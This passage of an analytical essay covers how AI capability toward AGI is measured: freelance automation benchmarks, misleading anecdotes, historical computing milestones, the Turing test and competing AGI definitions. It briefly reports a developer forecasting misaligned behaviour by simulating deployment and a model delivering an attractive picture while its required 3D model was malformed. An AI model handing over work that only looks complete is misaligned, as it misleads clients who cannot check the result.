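*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index and reported an automation rate of 2.5% for the best agent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's rate was originally 16.1%, calculated from 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

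Part of the rise may come from better elicitation. In the latest round, the agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. The center set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more to run, but this means the models' rates were not measured at equal cost.

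GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the freelance projects, although both benchmarks use professionals' real work. GDPval consists largely of office documents, while many of the freelance projects require the agent to operate design or editing software. A claim that a model performs "real work" at a professional level therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of work.

The index is also good evidence that Fable 5 falls short of Competent at this kind of work. Its average score is 15.8%, so it could match the professional at least half the time on at most about 32% of projects. That share would still be below half if sampling error had made the score a few points too low. Whether this keeps Fable 5 below Competent overall depends on how much freelance work of this kind belongs on the task list.

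Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones, so a time horizon is not a meaningful measure on this index. Current models still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet they need only a few minutes for some coding that would take a person hours. Astra's 12-hour time horizon on software therefore does not apply to work in general.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65% on the scoring guide. That score is too low for the job, because an employee who left out a third of what each assignment required would not keep it for long. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and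 none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

METR has moved in the same direction. Its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) describes those capabilities as increasingly difficult to measure and includes tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

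### How wide use misleads

Users do not report their experiences at random. If a million people each try something that a system manages once in 1,000 attempts, about 1,000 of them will have a remarkable success to report. Somebody who reads fifty posts about these successes cannot tell this system from one that nearly always succeeds. Posts about failures are just as hard to interpret. An anecdote can show that something happened once and help testers decide what to test, but a percentile requires a success rate, which requires knowing how many people tried.

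Some reported successes are mistakes. In October 2025, according to Huxiu, an OpenAI vice-president announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintained the list pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and OpenAI deleted the post. Huxiu also notes that nearly all its favourable examples of Astra's work came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. One of the company's demonstration clips compressed an operation of 2 minutes and 54 seconds into 15 seconds, according to a footnote.

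Other failures go unnoticed. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. It had matched human evaluators on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%. Users who lack the time or expertise to check the work may overrate it just as much. If so, wide use will overstate ability most in fields where people hire professionals because they can't judge the work themselves.

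A poor interface has the opposite effect, as with DALL-E 2. Wide use includes both skilled prompt writers and everybody else, so what we conclude from it depends on whose results we count. The average user's results are a good guide to what the public will get from the system. But a handful of users who can reliably get excellent work out of it are better evidence of when it first had an ability than a million who cannot.

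Slow adoption is weak evidence of low ability, because law and habit can keep people from using a capable system. A legal ban on AI diagnosis, for example, would leave few diagnoses to judge. People may also prefer to do things themselves. Morris and colleagues expect some enthusiasts to go on driving for pleasure after cars can drive themselves, and they see good reasons to keep AI out of some teaching and assessment.

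Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. A company might hire because AI cannot replace its staff or because AI has helped its business grow, so neither finding establishes what the systems can do.

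Users who have watched a model fail at a task several times will probably stop giving it that task. Recorded failures then become rarer even though the model has not improved, and these users may not notice when a later model can do the task.

### What better testing could have found

Several of these discoveries did not require a public release. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could have tried it on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The Remote Labor Index uses past commissions, so a developer could arrange to have a model tested on it before release. At $150 per project, running an agent on all 240 projects would cost at most $36,000, plus the evaluators' time. Somebody could have measured the gap between GDPval and freelance work as soon as the projects were collected.

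Testers can also find many rare failures by running a new model on requests that people made to an old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of false statements in cases that users had flagged. It also forecasts misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with what the developer intended) by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. Such tests still rely on use, either of earlier systems or inside the company. They will work less well if people give the new model different tasks because it is more capable.

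Longer trials before release could also have exposed some of the shop's problems. A developer can let a system run a business for four months before releasing it, but that is a long delay when companies release new models every few weeks. METR's standard evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks.

Testing for what nobody has thought of is much harder. Before people knew about chain-of-thought prompting, a tester could have found it only by inventing it. The same goes for tasks that people think of only once they are using the system. A large enough group of outside testers might make these discoveries first, but wide use has the advantage that millions of people with different aims and skills are searching at once, and they keep searching after a developer's testers have moved on to the next model.

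## Were earlier AI and computing milestones recognised only afterwards?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig predicted that people will look back on ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as the first true examples of AGI. They compared this to how people now regard ENIAC, an American machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

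They argue that generality made ENIAC a milestone. Its users could set it up to carry out sequences, loops and conditional steps, so it could work on many kinds of problem, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Later computers were far faster, more reliable and easier to use, but nobody thinks this disqualifies ENIAC. Similarly, the models of 2023 invented court cases and made arithmetic mistakes, but they could already handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images as well as text. Most importantly, they could pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, so unlike narrow systems, they could do tasks their engineers hadn't planned for.

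Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest four reasons why most commentators wouldn't call this AGI: mistrust of the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. They think the mistrust is partly justified. Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accused them of an "epic act of goal-post shifting".

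### ENIAC and its rivals

When the US Army unveiled ENIAC in February 1946, the press release from the War Department (1946) already called it "the first all-electronic general purpose computer ever developed". The release reported that ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained people 100 years of work. ENIAC took two weeks, including only two hours of electronic computing. The Army was praising its own machine, so the release doesn't show that experts agreed, but the claim was public from the start and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

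People also made the claim before ENIAC worked dependably. *The Neverending Quest for “Firsts”* (Hsu, 2016) cites a newspaper report that ENIAC spent only 5% of its 40-hour week on productive work, largely because of faults such as bad solder joints and shorted cables. It spent more than half its time on productive work only after engineers converted it to a new programming method in 1948.

The argument that did last for decades was about rival machines.

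| Machine | Completed | Electronic? | Could users give it a new program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Germany | 1941 | no, it used relays | yes |
| Atanasoff–Berry computer, United States | 1942 | yes | no |
| Colossus, Britain | 1943 | yes | disputed |
| ENIAC, United States | 1945 | yes | yes |

John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built a machine at Iowa State College that could only solve systems of up to 29 linear equations. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, had visited Atanasoff and studied the machine before work on ENIAC began. In *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc* (1973), a US federal court declared the ENIAC patent invalid and found that Mauchly and his partner had derived the automatic electronic digital computer from Atanasoff. The finding did not describe that computer as "general-purpose". Without the ruling, the patent's owner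 could have charged every computer manufacturer a fee.

Colossus was a British codebreaking machine, and almost nobody outside the project knew it existed. The government released photographs of it in October 1975, after what *The COLOSSUS*, by the computer scientist Brian Randell, calls an official silence of 32 years. Randell, who had interviewed veterans of the project, described Colossus as programmable, which made it a rival to ENIAC. In 2015, a British postage stamp called Colossus the world's first electronic digital computer.

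By then historians could read the wartime records, and Haigh and Priestley (2018) concluded from them in *Colossus and Programmability* that Colossus was neither programmable nor a computer. It could count but not multiply, and its users could choose what it counted but could not change the sequence of steps it followed. They compare it to a washing machine, whose owner can select a cycle but not write one. Both historians had previously accepted Colossus as a computer based on other people's accounts. Tommy Flowers, the engineer who led its construction, had always been reluctant to call it a computer, and wrote that when he designed it, "computers had not yet been invented".

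Haigh and Priestley distinguish whether people at the time called a machine a computer from whether it meets a definition chosen later. The same distinction applies to AGI. For Colossus, the answer to both questions is no, but the answers could easily differ for another machine. Historians who do not say which question they are answering may therefore argue indefinitely.

ENIAC's original title has held up fairly well when given in full. Hsu quotes a former museum curator's joke that anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun. For the machine's 80th anniversary, Magubane (2026), in *Penn’s ENIAC, the World’s First Electronic Computer, Turns 80*, used the short version in the headline and the longer "general-purpose, electronic, programmable computer" in the text. Admirers of Atanasoff can object to the headline but have little reason to object to the longer description.

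A deeper problem with the comparison is that generality is close to all-or-nothing in computers but comes in degrees in AI systems. Given enough memory and time, a machine that can run any program can do every calculation a modern computer can. Extra time would not have let a chatbot of 2023 do everything a model of 2026 can. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat the chatbots' errors like ENIAC's slowness, as a shortcoming that later models would reduce. But on a scale that counts performance as well as generality, those errors are why the chatbots ranked only as Emerging.

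### Kitty Hawk

Norvig has also compared the arrival of AGI with the Wright brothers' first powered flights at Kitty Hawk in 1903, in a post that Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* reproduces. Those flights are a much better example of late recognition. The longest of them lasted 59 seconds, and five local people saw it. The brothers avoided publicity while they looked for buyers, and many Europeans doubted their story until August 1908, when Wilbur Wright flew in front of crowds near Le Mans. A few public flights ended most of the doubt, long before many people used aeroplanes.

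The question of who had been first took longer to settle. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had twice failed to launch his piloted aeroplane in 1903. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss got a modified version briefly into the air, and the Smithsonian then displayed Langley's machine as the first *capable* of sustained flight with a person aboard. It withdrew the claim only in 1942. The two sides disagreed about whether Curtiss's changes had revealed an ability the machine already had or given it a new one. The same question arises about harnesses when interpreting GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

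### Milestones that people accepted at once

People recognised several narrow AI milestones as soon as they happened. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine, but few others doubted the result. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

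AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, was tested against laboratory results rather than a human opponent. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it entered CASP14, the 14th round of a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out or soon will, and give entrants only the sequences. Assessors who don't know who made each prediction score it from 0 to 100 by how much of it lies close to the real structure. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest, had suggested that a score of about 90 would rival laboratory methods. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4, and the organisers immediately described the problem as largely solved for single proteins.

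In each case, people accepted only a limited claim. They accepted that Deep Blue had won its match, but six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. Two equally good players who draw half their games each have about a 39% chance of winning such a match. CASP14 tested AlphaFold 2 on dozens of proteins, so its result was much better evidence of a lasting ability. Even so, biologists objected to headlines announcing that AlphaFold had solved protein folding, because the program predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it.

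People also disagreed about what the chess result meant. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that many people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until a machine won. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks we downgrade each ability once machines acquire it, so that we can keep seeing humans as special. There may be some truth in this, but people also had a more respectable reason to change their minds. Before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that championship chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue's win was strong evidence that it did not, because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

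### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this three-party version in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then chose the one they believed was human. The judges were undergraduates at the university and people recruited online, and nearly 500 people took part across the experiments. Some of the models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a particular human character with a particular way of writing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the results:

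| System | Persona prompt | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot of the 1960s | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real people, while LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from chance. The study also included a replication with 15-minute conversations.

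AI had apparently passed the Turing test, one of the field's oldest goals, but this barely made the news, according to Scientific American. That was partly because nobody had agreed on a pass mark. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. By that standard, GPT-4.5 passed even without the persona, since judges were right only 64% of the time. If judges have to choose the machine as often as the person, it passed only with the persona. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* wanted it to pass under different conditions before anyone called it a pass.

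More seriously, the score does not follow general ability. GPT-4o could write code and translate between dozens of languages, but judges took it for the human slightly less often than ELIZA, which mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Bergen explains that the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. Judges might recognise a model as a machine if it answered every question brilliantly. GPT-4.5's result is impressive as imitation and a good reason to trust strangers online less, but we can learn little from it about which AGI level the model had reached.

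### What made the difference?

Having a clear opponent does not explain why people accepted some results much more readily than others. They accepted AlphaFold 2, which was compared with laboratory measurements, more readily than Turing test results, for which machines competed directly with people.

A rule fixed beforehand helps people recognise a milestone when it happens, and Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 all had one, but a rule isn't enough. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test at the Royal Society in London set a pass mark of 30%. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges. The organisers announced that it had passed, but many AI researchers dismissed the announcement because they did not accept that fooling a third of the judges showed intelligence.

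The best explanation for why some milestones were recognised immediately seems to be that the claims made about them were narrow. "A computer beat the world champion" covers only one match, so there was little left to argue about once the match was over. "Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time" is equally secure. Disputes begin when somebody uses such a result to support a wider claim, for example that a machine can think. The explanation also fits ENIAC, whose title is contested only when its adjectives are dropped. An AGI level is always a wider claim, because it covers many tasks that no tester has set. A handful of famous cases cannot prove this explanation, and they may be famous partly because their results were so clear.

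### Why some discoveries have no exact date

Even when experts agree that something happened, they may be unable to say when. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) illustrates this with the discovery of oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, phlogiston being a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct gas by about 1777, but he thought it formed only when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat.

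Priestley collected oxygen but misunderstood what it was. For Kuhn, a discovery involves recognising both that something exists and what it is, which can take years. *Scientific Discovery*, a philosophical discussion of the case, notes that by this standard Lavoisier cannot simply be called the discoverer either, because his understanding, though better than Priestley's, was also mistaken. Kuhn was willing to say that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by 1777 or soon after, but he considered any more exact date arbitrary.

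The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly declared in January 2026 that AGI was here but that we would never know exactly when it had arrived. This is coherent, since an event can be real without a sharp beginning. But chemists could narrow the discovery of oxygen to a few years because they eventually agreed on what oxygen is. There is no such agreement about AGI, so the range of possible dates is much wider. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would put its arrival no later than 2023, while others say that it hasn't happened.

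The philosopher Arthur Danto identified a different obstacle in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). Some sentences describe an event by referring to something that happened later. Danto called these narrative sentences, and one of his examples is "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618." He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything at the moment it happens, including what people are thinking. Even this chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618, because the war did not end until 1648.

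Whether "AGI was created in 2026" is a narrative sentence depends on what the speaker means by AGI. If it means a system that can match the median skilled adult on nine tenths of an agreed list of tasks, the sentence refers to nothing after 2026, and good tests could in principle establish it that year. If it means the technology that transformed the economy, or the system from which all later AI descended, even the Ideal Chronicler could not write the sentence in 2026. Greg Brockman's remark about looking back on this period fits either meaning. ENIAC's title is of the first kind because it compares the machine only with earlier ones, so an Army press office could announce it in 1946. The title "the ancestor of the modern computer" would have had to wait until later machines had descended from ENIAC.

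Under the first meaning, the sentence could still be impossible to establish in 2026, because it implies that AGI did not exist in 2025. Somebody would have to show that no earlier system qualified, including any that a company had kept to itself. In 1946 hardly anyone who read about ENIAC could have checked whether it was first, because Colossus was still secret.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing an outcome can distort people's judgement of how likely it was and their memory of what they predicted. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and then asked how likely each outcome had been, given the events beforehand. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had heard none, even when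 he told them to answer as if they did not know it. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

If historians in 2040 settle on 2026 as the year of AGI, the evidence from 2026 will probably seem clearer to them than it was at the time. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 will look like an obvious sign, and the freelance projects that models were still failing will look like a detail. If progress stalls instead, those failures may look like an obvious warning. Experts may also misremember their views, so a 2040 survey asking when they first believed AGI had arrived would be poor evidence of what they believed in 2026. Dated predictions are much better evidence, particularly if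 they include a probability and specify the system and the definition of AGI.

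## Why do experts give the same models different levels?

Experts can agree on every test result and still put a model at different levels, because they disagree about what counts as achieving AGI.

### Rival definitions

Some definitions, including Levels of AGI, are based on performance on tasks. In practice, if a system does expert-quality work across a wide range of tasks, it seems unnecessary to require more before calling it general. But performance on a list of tasks is only as general as the list, and a company that wants to announce AGI can choose tasks its model does well.

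OpenAI's charter, as Todd quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition links AGI to jobs, which most people care about, and the labour market supplies a ready-made list of tasks. But economic value is different from mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A company may also replace a worker with software that does the job worse but is much cheaper.

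A lot of money has depended on what counts as AGI. J. E. Aguilera Briones recounts in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. OpenAI would declare when AGI had been reached, and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. A company's financial interest in the definition is a reason to check who chose the threshold, though it does not make the definition wrong.

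François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system learns skills at tasks it was not prepared for. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument behind this definition, which is that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, one after ten practice rounds and the other after ten million. Chollet's definition ranks the first far higher, while a definition based on performance ranks them equal. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard to prepare for, but a critic can reply that they may measure an aptitude for one type of puzzle.

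### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They argue that a test of general intelligence should cover the abilities people have, because people are the only existing example of it. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

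| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, which includes tasks such as summarising the ending of a story the user shared yesterday. Developers partly get around this by letting models read very long texts, such as a project's whole history, in a single request. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them here, because they are expensive and fail on work that takes weeks. Someone who counts only performance would give credit whenever the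 workaround completed the task.

Abilities with the same name can also get very different scores. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models reached at least the 98th percentile of people on working memory, but GPT-5 earned only 4 points out of 10 for it in the other paper. The two papers may have tested different models, but the breadth of the test also matters. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and lost all six points on sounds, images, video and combinations of them.

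Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the total score is very precise. People grade the systems by hand and may reach different scores, and equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They also warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because a sum lets strength in mathematics make up for missing memory. He recalculated GPT-5's score, which was 58% in the first version of the paper. Weak abilities lower the result much more under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and GPT-5 gets 16%. Fourati's own measure averages over a range of such formulas, from lenient to severe, and gives 24%.

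The 16% depends on how Fourati handles a zero. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which would make a true geometric mean zero, so he replaces that score with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. His general point still holds, though. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Whether that counts as a small step towards AGI or a huge one depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses.

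In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the original scores. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and doesn't show how far AI is from AGI today.

### The case that AGI had already arrived

The strongest case from before GPT-6 Astra appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They began with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

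They then removed requirements that people do not meet either. Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists perfection and mastery of every subject among them. They also did not require a general intelligence to work like a human mind or surpass it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their next argument, that we should judge machines the way we judge other people. We infer people's intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve, without ever looking inside their heads to check that they understand.

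Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation of the kind a Turing test examines. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and hardly any human reaches the third. They concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

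They also answered several objections:

- **Models make things up.** People also have false memories and state them confidently.
- **Models have no body.** Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- **Models do not set their own goals.** An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.
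- **Models need far more data than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to get good plays just as well as one who took a single year.

The chess example directly contradicts Chollet's definition. Chollet and the four authors could watch both players train, agree on every move played, and still disagree about whether the faster learner was more intelligent.

The essay's most persuasive argument is that models and people should be held to the same standard. Very few people could pass the second tier, and we do not conclude that the rest lack general intelligence.

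Other claims that AGI has arrived use a lower standard. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, defines "minimum viable AGI" as a system that can think, plan and achieve goals, and is flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. Attempting a task is much easier than doing it as well as the median skilled adult, so the post's claim could be true even if both models were only Emerging on the DeepMind scale.

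### Replies to the *Nature* essay

The appeal to consistency has a weakness, which is that models' abilities go together much less than people's do. When somebody wins a mathematics medal, we can guess that they can also follow a map. But in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition*, the systems that reached the 98th percentile on working memory scored below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning, which involves visual patterns and puzzles. A medal is therefore weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's. Chen and colleagues can reply that they relied on evidence from many fields, but they still need direct evidence for each kind of task, which we often wouldn't need for a person.

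Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks are narrow and that developers train for them. Their best example compares how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same ratings, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, and the models generally did not.

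Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could explain such a small gain. They also say that models solve open mathematical problems mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, which is harder to believe after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the essay. It defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but treats objections about tasks that need a body as biased towards humans. A disembodied alien might be extremely intelligent and still fail this definition. Excluding physical tasks from the definition, as Levels of AGI does, could fix this.

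Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up its answers in a table that lists a good reply to every possible message, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin therefore thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not once you know that somebody is making convincing fakes.

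The table shows that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, though it doesn't show that language models resemble the table. It is also a weak objection to Levels of AGI, which ignores how a system works. Maudlin could accept every percentile measured for a model and still deny, without contradiction, that the model was intelligent.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism explains their behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that they understand anything. Vannacci would accept AGI only if a system did things that its known mechanism could not fully explain. This seems too strict, because a program's workings always explain what it does, so no program could qualify. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists fully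 explained the brain, we wouldn't need to suppose that people understand anything either.

### Tasks at which almost everyone does better

Todd makes the strongest case against arrival, and his argument does not depend on what happens inside a model. Writing at about the time of GPT-5.4, he accepted that AI was superhuman at some tasks and expert at others, but listed several at which it was worse than almost all people:

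- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding its way around websites and other visual environments
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, for example while running a vending machine
- learning from experience over longer periods, and knowing how confident to be

Todd has found whole kinds of ordinary task at which nearly everybody beats the models, which is a different objection from saying that they fail at things experts find hard. The *Nature* essay's reply, that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, is true but does not answer him.

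Defenders of the models often answer that the models already have the ability and only lack the right harness. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the skills themselves, and that if nobody has built the harness yet, we don't yet have AGI. The defenders are sometimes right about the cause, since two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But someone had to find those settings, and nobody has found any that make a model reliable at running a shop.

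Parts of the list are out of date. Todd wrote that the best models could not match children at *Pokémon*, and Sol has since beaten one of the games. The broader pattern has lasted longer. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found in August that models' strongest abilities included language, factual memory and social cognition. Their weakest included planning actions, working out the means to an end, and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight).

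Todd wants a demanding definition because an AI that can do only some of what people do remains a tool, while one that can do almost all of it could act as an independent worker, which might cause explosive economic growth or lead to people losing control. He also worries that if we call current models AGI, the public will conclude that AGI is no big deal. *AGI is Here* announces AGI's arrival in the hope of waking people up. Both want to warn people, but they disagree about which use of the word does that better, and the answer depends on how readers react rather than on what the models can do.

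### Dropping the term

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna would rather abandon the term. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "AI" is largely a marketing label for many kinds of automation, and that people who talk about AGI have no agreed idea of what intelligence is. They think it is more useful to ask what a particular system automates, who benefits and who is harmed.

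*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* essay, argues a milder version of this view. It criticises the essay for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but sees a bigger problem in the question itself.

Bender and Hanna's argument works well against announcements that give no definition or test. Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave neither when they said in September 2026 that AGI was here, as AGI Society notes. The argument is weaker against a claim that specifies the tasks, the people and the required percentile, because anyone can check such a claim whatever label it uses. Todd also recommends more precise terms where possible, such as AI that can automate AI research, but expects people to keep saying "AGI" because the alternatives are less catchy.

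### One claim judged by several definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, sets out a procedure called DAF-AGI for judging the definitions themselves. It rates each as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth, rather than letting the claimant choose the tasks?
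3. Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify the people or standard for comparison?
5. Do results stay comparable over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict and who may change the rules. No definition got the highest rating on all five criteria.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

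| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Task performance | can be accepted, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economically valuable work | undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Position on a scale (Levels of AGI) | rejected, because the systems are only Emerging |
| Profile of mental abilities | rejected, mainly because of long-term memory |
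| Efficiency in learning new skills | rejected, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing (the definition refuses to set a threshold) | no verdict |

The claim is appealing partly because of the phrase "well-educated adult". Beating such a person at many tasks is far easier than matching their whole range of abilities, but the two sound similar.

This illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence about how often it occurs. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and admits that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The claim combines arguments from 2023 to 2025 and is not a quotation. It mentions only "many" tasks, so it was likely to satisfy the most lenient definition and fail the others. A more carefully defended claim, such as the one in *Nature*, might have done better. Treating Levels of AGI separately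 from task performance also adds to the apparent disagreement, because Levels of AGI is a stricter measure of task performance.

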